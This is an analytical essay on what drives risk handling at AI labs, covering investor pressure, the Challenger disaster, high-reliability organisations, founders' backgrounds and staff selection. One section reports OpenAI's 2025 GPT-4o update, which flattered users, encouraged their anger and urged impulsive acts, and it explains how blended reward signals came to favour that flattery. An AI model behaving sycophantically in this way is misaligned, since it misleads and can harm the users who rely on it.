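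But this could be a selection effect, since academics who already share industry's interests may be more likely to choose co-authors from companies. The study also omitted work that companies kept secret, so it probably understates how far their norms differ from academic ones.

### Labs that still differ

Labs under similar pressure from investors and competitors still behave differently, which is evidence against the view that these pressures decide their priorities. DeepSeek publishes its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable ones closed. Investors also lack full formal control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both let self-appointed guardians override investors and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit.

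Defenders of the structural view reply that the labs differ less each year. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a public purpose, and xAI gave up that legal form after about a year, according to law-class slides by Gadinis (2026). Anthropic's guardians are also less secure than they look. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of investors remove them. If investors accept guardians only when they can dismiss them, the investors still set the terms.

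The evidence for convergence is mixed, though. OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's legal form, while xAI moved from that form to the ordinary corporate form of Google and Meta. Two companies with the same form can also balance profit and public benefit very differently. A proper test would track the same decisions at every lab for several years, such as how long each tests a model before release or how much computing it gives to safety research. Even if the labs grew more alike on those measures, the cause might be copying or staff moving between labs rather than investors. And if defenders of the structural view treat every remaining difference as one that competition has not yet removed, no evidence could count against their view. They should at least accept as a counterexample a lab that turned down a large and profitable line of business for years and remained at the frontier.

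## The case that everyday working norms decide how risk is handled

Founders and investors are seldom present when an engineer decides whether to report an odd test result. The engineer will probably do what colleagues did the last time something similar happened. If a company makes most of its decisions about risk this way, its habits could make it reckless even with a cautious founder and patient investors.

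The best-known study of such habits is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

### How damaged seals became normal

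Each booster consisted of stacked segments. Two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly at ignition, although the designers had expected the pressure to close it. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, disagreed about how far it opened, but after more tests they concluded that the seals would hold.

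On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned about 0.05 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring. Nobody had predicted this. The engineers investigated and blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring. By 1984, laboratory tests had shown that a ring could lose nearly twice as much rubber and still seal. The damage was therefore within a safety margin, and the engineers recorded it as an acceptable risk.

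That made the next damaged ring easier to accept. When damage recurred, engineers compared it with the margin, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. In 1985 they found that gas had burned through one primary ring and begun to damage the backup. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction before each flight, as its procedures allowed. Any damage had been a surprise in 1981, but by 1985 people were asking only whether it was worse than before. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm.

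The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, thought the safety margin made no sense. The designers had intended the rings not to burn at all, so a ring that had burned a third of the way through was evidence that something was wrong, however much rubber remained.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be slow to seal. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineers had observations but no calculation linking cold to failure. NASA normally required numbers in its reviews, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

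Nobody that night compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. These joints had suffered heat damage on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

In Vaughan's account, managers followed the rules, which had come to require proof that a launch was dangerous. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more weight on pressures at NASA and Thiokol that kept the engineers' warnings from stopping the launch. The two views are compatible, because a tight schedule gives people a reason to ask doubters for proof. But if pressure was the main cause, better habits alone would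 not have saved the crew.

### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began studying several of these "high-reliability organisations", including US Navy aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later developed the research, described a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony.

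Kroll and colleagues drew on this research, and on disasters such as Chernobyl, to advise organisations that build AI. They wrote that reliable organisations reward maintenance as well as invention and give people overlapping duties so that they check one another. When something fails, such organisations try to improve the system before they look for someone to blame.

However, Kroll and colleagues warned that managers cannot simply install a culture. For example, experiments suggest that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the role as a formality. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

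It also matters whether managers have agreed in advance which concerns will stop the work. Kroll and colleagues gave the example of the "error budget" that engineers use to keep large websites running. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but the engineers' culture makes it deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants a delay therefore doesn't have to win the argument again each time.

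Research on disasters and research on reliable organisations have opposite weaknesses. The first leaves out hurried companies that avoided disaster, while the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had already done well. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents in the American nuclear weapons system, which had seemed a model of reliability. Unlike AI labs, the aircraft carriers in the Berkeley research also don't risk losing customers to a rival that releases a product first.

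These methods may also be a poor fit for AI. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, high-reliability engineering assumes that people know exactly what a device should do, what conditions it will face and how it works. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Better habits could make staff more likely to report a strange test result, but would not help them interpret it.

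### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer explanation three days later. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first post as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

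The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model probably became flattering. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

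An invented example shows how small changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 6 and 9. If the ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the scores are

$$\text{honest} = 8 - 2w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 5 + 4w$$

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 0.5. If three changes each effectively add 0.2 to *w*, no single change makes the flattering answer win, but all three together do, by 7.4 to 6.8. Engineers who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong.

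Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

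The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics, and it launched the model because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Trying the update on more users would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery at the time and a larger trial would only have measured that enjoyment more precisely. Much like Thiokol's engineers, the expert testers had noticed a real problem but could not express it in the form that decision-makers trusted.

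That similarity does not make the episode a case of normalised deviance, which requires a history of ignored warnings. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May. If testers had voiced similar doubts about earlier updates, and those launches had gone well, managers would have learned to discount such doubts. OpenAI doesn't mention any such history in its account.

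Competition may also have influenced the decision, since what users like is close to what brings in revenue. OpenAI wrote the account itself, and a faulty process is less embarrassing to admit than a commercial motive. But the rollout finished on a Friday and staff began a full rollback the following Monday, which suggests that they had not wanted this much flattery. Carelessness about what the tests measured seems the more likely explanation, though user complaints also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw the update.

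OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. This is close to the advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend, but an error budget sets a numerical limit, and OpenAI did not say how serious a tester's doubt must be to block a launch.

### Speed and redundancy at OpenAI

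Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until mid-2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company had a strong preference for action. During his year there, the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000. When he first asked about plans for the next quarter, colleagues told him there were none. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch one.

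French-Owen's team of about 17 people then built Codex in seven weeks. Most nights they worked until 11 or midnight, and five stayed until 4 a.m. before the launch. He remembered this fondly, but such schedules worry safety researchers, because tired people miss problems and a fixed launch date leaves little time to investigate.

French-Owen thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assumed. Many people worked on it, mainly on practical harms such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as a model that seeks power. He also noticed that researchers chose problems that interested them, so work that seemed boring or already solved probably would not get done. A high-reliability organisation would worry about this, because repeating a check that has always passed is boring.

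David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, judged its speed much more harshly. He had helped to draft the company's framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In his October essay in the Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports but had "far less redundancy and rigor", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

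Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He said in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the practice had worked well for chatbots. But newer systems act in the world, and he thought they needed protections like those at airlines, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

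Redundancy works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss one fault in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. But if a shared weakness makes both miss even one fault in 500, the combined failure rate is at least 20 times as high. The shuttle's backup ring was made of the same rubber as the primary, so cold stiffened both. OpenAI's automated tests and user trials also shared a weakness, because neither measured flattery.

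OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The previous month, Sam Altman had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The company's pause in product work after the Hugging Face incident supports this reply, but it also fits Robinson's complaint because it came after something had gone wrong.

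Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson led the team that documented models for outsiders and was not a programmer. He saw many launches up close, but perhaps less of the daily engineering. He had also left in protest, whereas French-Owen left on good terms and said he might return. Both say that OpenAI moved very fast and that their colleagues meant well, which is fairly credible because they had opposite reasons to slant their accounts. Neither could compare OpenAI with its rivals from the inside.

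### People whose job is to object

Many technology companies employ staff to raise ethical problems with their products. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed these employees for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found that company policies often had little to do with daily practice. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn about products and persuade colleagues.

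As a result, people who objected took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups. An ethics specialist with no formal power to stop a launch has to persuade a product manager, who may miss a target if the launch is delayed. The specialist may need that manager's goodwill for the next product, so it can be sensible for the specialist to stay silent about a doubtful case, even if that is bad for users.

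In an earlier study, *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found that people in these jobs had to work within their companies' usual assumptions, including the idea that ethics should not cost more than the market will bear. A norm like that brings commercial pressure into daily decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the norm or the pressure determined the outcome.

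Both studies covered technology companies in general, not just AI labs, and relied on the people most likely to notice when a company ignored ethics. A product manager might remember the same meetings differently. Still, the measurement problem also appears in OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o launch, and reorganisation affects the labs too. Lawfare reported that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

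### Scores for written commitments

Outsiders can seldom watch such meetings, so they often judge labs by their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

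The companies scored poorly on risk culture, with eight of the 12 getting 10 per cent or less for building awareness of risk into daily work. The chipmaker Nvidia came first on that criterion with 75 per cent, partly for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest on whether staff can speak up safely, with 90 per cent each. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the executive in charge of the framework.

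These scores measure what companies wrote. Anthropic earned its 50 per cent for daily risk awareness by promising regular training in information security, and xAI earned the same score partly by saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Google DeepMind scored only 10 per cent for leaders' commitment to managing risk, but the company describes its framework as a supplement to Google's other safety practices, so some of the missing commitments may be in other documents.

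Many promises also leave managers room to do as they like. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having an internal group that advises its leaders on safety, but the leaders can make decisions without it. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes clear promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

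Even a clear rule has little effect if nobody checks whether the company follows it. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it.

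## Do founders' backgrounds explain why labs chose different strategies?

People often explain an AI lab's strategy by its founders' earlier work. On this view, DeepMind began with games because Demis Hassabis used to design them, OpenAI runs many projects at once because Sam Altman was an investor, and Anthropic builds ever larger models because its founders had shown that larger models work better. People came up with these plausible explanations after they knew what the labs had done. A fairer test is whether labs with different founders made the same choices, and whether a lab's choices changed while its founders' backgrounds stayed the same.

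### DeepMind and the appeal of games

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who coded the hit game *Theme Park* at 17, according to the Royal Society. He later founded a games company and took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on the mathematical theory of intelligent machines. With the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, they set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems.

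DeepMind's first well-known result is weak evidence that Hassabis's background shaped the lab's strategy, even though it seems to fit his career in game design and neuroscience. In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen and the score. The program stored its past moves and replayed them during training, which its researchers compared to the way the brain replays memories. But a computer scientist had proposed this kind of replay in 1992, and games suit AI research in general because they are cheap to run and give a clear score. A lab also did not need a games designer to choose games. OpenAI's founders had not designed any, yet their lab spent years on a program for the video game Dota 2. They may have been copying DeepMind.

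DeepMind had nothing to sell when Google bought it. In Nobel Prize Outreach's interview *Demis Hassabis*, the DeepMind co-founder explained that his research needed a lot of expensive computers, so it made sense to use private money. Andrej Karpathy, then an AI researcher at Tesla, estimated in 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, not counting computing. Google's parent company made about $20 billion in profit that year. Because its owner was so rich, DeepMind could publish more than 1,000 papers without looking for customers.

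### OpenAI in its founders' emails

Much of the evidence on OpenAI's early years comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI, accused his co-founders of betraying a shared plan to run it as a non-profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The court never decided whether anyone had broken a promise. The case made public many of the founders' emails, which are collected online in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

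In 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many start-ups. That May he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world but researchers could earn as much as successful start-up employees. OpenAI's first job offers combined a salary of $175,000 with a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. Few people in another job could have offered that stake, so Altman's background probably shaped how OpenAI paid its first staff.

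The other leaders were Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher from Google. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, although for now sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

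The OpenAI founders' view of how much money they needed changed much more. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that large computing clusters mattered less than good ideas. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they all considered starting a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control, the others refused, and he left in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The founders' earlier careers were the same in 2019 as in 2016, but they now thought that advanced AI would cost far more.

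Each side in the lawsuit quoted selectively. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) points out that Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic" but omitted that he was discussing how to turn it into a company. OpenAI's extracts are also a selection, but some are unflattering. In one, Brockman wrote in his journal that if they set up a for-profit without Musk, Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him.

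### xAI and DeepSeek

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit competitor to OpenAI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He said its purpose was to understand the universe. Its first product was Grok, a chatbot for paying users of his social network X. Within two years it had built one of the world's largest AI data centres.

Musk's emails foreshadowed much of this. In 2017 he insisted that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a for-profit OpenAI, although he added that this would change quickly. In 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that only Tesla's money could give them any chance against Google. He later merged xAI with SpaceX. Because he wrote these emails years before he started xAI, they are better evidence of a founder's influence than an explanation worked out afterwards. They are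 weaker evidence on openness. xAI published its first large model for anyone to download in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, partly for being too closed. He may have believed in openness, or he may have wanted to embarrass a rival.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, which used machine learning to trade shares. The fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. DeepSeek therefore began with money and equipment, and had no outside investors waiting for a product. Liang said in a 2024 interview that publishing models earned the company respect and helped it attract talent. Sutskever had given much the same reason for openness in 2016, so two founders with very different careers both saw it as a way for a new lab to recruit.

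The best data on DeepSeek concern its staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of contributors to the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known employers or universities, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one, most of them for a single year. The study also disputed the claim that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced researchers. Their median citation count was 249, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1 model, but the typical DeepSeek researcher scored slightly higher on another common measure of research record.

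These figures probably overstate the DeepSeek team's experience and ties abroad. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue that matches papers to authors automatically and can merge people with the same name, which is a particular problem with Chinese names in Latin letters. A merged record credits a researcher with someone else's citations and foreign posts. Some of the supposed DeepSeek researchers had posts at American hospitals, and the study lists Liang among those who had moved back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts of his life place his studies and career in China.

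### Why seven people left OpenAI

Anthropic's seven founders had varied careers. Dario Amodei had done AI research at Baidu and Google. His sister Daniela had worked in campaign politics and then at Stripe, Brockman's old company, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist, and Sam McCandlish worked with him on scaling. Jack Clark had been a technology journalist, and Tom Brown had co-founded a start-up. Chris Olah had received $100,000 at 19 from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation to do independent research, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. Thiel had also provided much of the money for Altman's first venture fund, according to The Indian Express.

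Anthropic's founders usually give safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI in December 2020. They wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Dario Amodei told Time he hoped Anthropic's existence would make other organisations "become more like us", Financial Express reports.

Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, found plenty of evidence for this account but also a more personal quarrel. According to The Decoder's summary of her report, *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models and felt that OpenAI's leaders overlooked him, for example by leaving him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. The two men had also disagreed about whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial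 general intelligence to governments, an idea that Amodei, unlike Brockman, found completely unacceptable.

These motives are hard to separate, because someone who distrusts his managers will also be reluctant to trust them with a dangerous technology. Hagey's report appeared in 2026, when the companies were bitter rivals, so her sources may have remembered old quarrels as worse than they were.

Worry about safety did not divide those who left OpenAI from those who stayed. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* describes a trophy exhibited at the Musk trial, shaped like a golden donkey's backside. Amodei had helped award it to Joshua Achiam, an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei later left OpenAI, while Achiam stayed and is now its chief futurist.

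### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

These two labs are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because their founders had worked for the same employer, in the same city and with the same method. Before that, both groups included a former Google researcher and someone from Stripe. The clearest difference in background is between the chief executives, since Altman had been an investor and Amodei a scientist.

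The shared method was scaling. Four of the ten authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), written mostly at OpenAI, went on to co-found Anthropic. They measured a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. When model size and data grew in step with computing power *C*, the loss *L* fell roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's loss by about 11 per cent. Anyone who accepts this result and wants to stay at the frontier has to keep raising much larger sums, whatever their previous career.

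Both companies have done so. Anthropic had about $800 billion of computing commitments by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. He read its share prospectus as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to The State of AI, a news site. This is one person's account, and he left in protest, but few critics have worked at both labs.

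Their products differed much more. Anyone could use ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, whereas Anthropic offered its first Claude model only to users it had approved. Amodei has since said that Anthropic had a working version in mid-2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. By the time Claude was widely available, OpenAI had won the consumer market. Anthropic concentrated on businesses, and by November 2025 it led that market with a 32 per cent share, according to Observer.

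Research on spin-offs suggests the two companies would differ most on whatever made the founders leave. But Hagey's account includes no quarrel about whether to sell to consumers or businesses. If Amodei's account of the delay is right, the founders' caution led to the business strategy indirectly, by losing them the consumer market.

In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, and OpenAI took a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had walked away from. The contract was worth $200 million, only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of that year, but the government then banned its agencies from using Claude and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal fits Amodei's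 earlier objection to selling the most powerful AI to governments, though not perfectly, because Anthropic had been willing to work for the Pentagon on other terms.

The two chief executives also talk about safety differently. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When the magazine asked about his changing commitments, he replied that his field changes extremely quickly. But in 2015 he had written to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and had proposed that OpenAI's board approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He was already an investor then, so his career cannot explain why his tone changed. Amodei has kept some distance too, saying in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist,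 although he sympathised with some of the movement's ideas.

### Altman the investor

Huxiu's Chinese article *拆解Anthropic* ("Taking Anthropic apart", 2026) gives the fullest version of the claim about Altman's career. Drawing on conversations with people close to Altman, it argues that he learned at Y Combinator to make many bets at once, prefers new ideas to patient improvement and seldom says no to a team. It also repeats a rumour that OpenAI once had about 300 internal projects.

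The timing does not fit this explanation well. In July 2017 OpenAI was already working on the Dota program, a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, simulated robot athletes, ways of fooling image-recognition systems and a possible merger with a chip company. The emails show Brockman and Sutskever reporting on this research, and Altman did not become chief executive until March 2019. Over the next three years, under his leadership, OpenAI put more of its effort into language models and closed its robotics team, although it also built image and speech models. It then branched out much further once ChatGPT had brought it a huge audience and many willing investors. In March 2026, still under Altman, OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, and made coding its first priority at a time when Anthropic was doing well with coding tools.

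Money and customers explain this sequence better. Google and Meta also run many AI projects at once without a start-up investor in charge, but both have billions of users and large profits. Anthropic had raised only about a third as much as OpenAI, according to the Huxiu article. In 2021, when the company was struggling to raise money, one of its founders wrote a memo arguing that it should focus on coding. It set the idea aside when fundraising became easier and returned to coding only after ChatGPT had taken the consumer market. Anthropic's focus therefore owed a good deal to a shortage of money.

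An investing career also does not necessarily lead a founder to pursue many projects. Investors spread their own money across companies, but they commonly tell each start-up to do one thing well. Daniel Gross, a start-up investor and former Y Combinator partner, helped found Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever in 2024 and was its first chief executive. The company said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

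Altman's experience shows more clearly in how OpenAI raised money. In January 2018 Karpathy thought Tesla was the only realistic source of enough money. Within two months Altman was designing an investment with a capped return, and several large companies seemed willing to buy it. Altman had learned to solve this kind of problem in his previous job, though an engineer or a scientist might have found the same solution.

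Sam Altman's motives are much harder to read. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve, and they asked whether building AGI was truly his main motivation. They had worked with him for nearly two years, so an outsider is unlikely to understand his motives better from his CV alone.

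### The two labs as blueprints

The Stanford researchers' three questions about how a founder organises people are another way to compare the labs. The answers in the table are an illustrative judgement. The Stanford project did not study either company, and neither company describes itself in these terms.

| Question | OpenAI, 2015–16 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why people stay | Challenging work | Emotional attachment to the firm and its mission |
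| Whom to hire | People with long-term potential | People who fit in |
| How to control work | Peers and shared culture | Peers and shared culture |

Musk advised OpenAI's first staff to look for people who were "obviously brilliant", even if they had not finished a degree. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 to help fend off offers from DeepMind. Anthropic interviews candidates separately on culture and refused to match the pay that Meta offered its staff, according to Huxiu. Judging by these practices, Anthropic fits the commitment blueprint, while OpenAI falls between the star and engineering blueprints.

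The comparison is rough. OpenAI's founders also appealed to their mission, and Anthropic can more easily refuse a bidding war now that its shares have made many employees rich. The two columns also describe periods ten years apart, because the founders' emails cover OpenAI's beginnings and there is no similar record for Anthropic.

Huxiu attributes Anthropic's culture to the power struggles Amodei had seen at Baidu and OpenAI, rather than to his training as a scientist. The division of shares partly supports this. Six of Anthropic's seven founders hold between 240.6 million and 244 million shares each, a gap of less than 2 per cent, whereas Musk had wanted 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI in 2017. But Brockman had also favoured an equal split that year. Anthropic's founders included a brother and sister and several former housemates, who may have found it easier to agree.

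### What a handful of labs can establish

Safe Superintelligence alone disproves the rule that a lab run by an investor always has many projects. Investors might still tend to start more projects than scientists do, but only a much larger group of labs could show this. The dates of the emails also help, because they show which choices came before the supposed cause.

Neither kind of evidence helps much with DeepSeek. It became famous for training models cheaply, although its $6 million figure covered only the final training run. A hedge fund might teach its engineers to get the most out of every chip, but DeepSeek is also the only Chinese lab of the six and the only one that US export controls prevent from buying the best chips. Either fact could have forced it to economise, whoever founded it.

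## Do people bring their beliefs to the labs or acquire them there?

A few founders chose each lab's first projects, but thousands of employees now train the models, test them and argue about when to release them. Many of them hold a view of AI that is much less common elsewhere. In August 2026, 91 per cent of the Anthropic staff who answered a company survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Employees may have held this view before they joined, in which case a lab shapes its staff's beliefs mainly through hiring, or they may have acquired it at work from their colleagues, their managers or their experience of the technology.

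### Who goes to work on AI

AI researchers were an unusual group before any lab hired them. Many have doctorates, and most people with new AI doctorates now go into industry. In 2011, companies and universities in the United States and Canada each hired about 41 per cent of new AI doctorate holders, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. By 2022, the universities' share had fallen to 20 per cent.

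Women earned fewer than one in five North American AI doctorates in the 2010s, according to the Computing Research Association's annual surveys. The field is more mixed by nationality. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of these, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures describe the whole field, and the labs may differ.

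A lab's mix of people can affect its average opinion even if nobody persuades anybody. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public, and that male experts were more optimistic than female ones. But having more men than women probably explains little of the labs' outlook. In an invented example where 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are optimists, a workforce that is 80 per cent male would be 56 per cent optimists, only six points more than an evenly balanced one.

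Anthropic's recruits have become more experienced. The share of juniors among its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent as AI agents took over more of the coding, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. Both changes probably make selection more important. Experienced people are more likely to have settled opinions about AI, and interviewers may find it harder to recognise good judgement in somebody who disagrees with the company about where AI is going.

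### How selection alone can create a culture

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers expect AI to transform the economy soon, and that these believers are four times as likely as the others to join a lab. If 20 per cent of the believers join, so do 5 per cent of the other 800. That makes 40 people from each group, so believers are half of the lab's recruits although they are only a fifth of the field. In general, if a share *p* of the field are believers and they are *r* times as likely to join, their share of the recruits is

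$$s = \frac{rp}{rp + (1 - p)}$$

If recruiters are also twice as likely to hire a believer as any other applicant, *r* rises from 4 to 8 and believers become two-thirds of the recruits. If 10 per cent of believers and 30 per cent of the others then leave each year, believers will make up 77 per cent of those who remain after two years, even though nobody has changed their mind.

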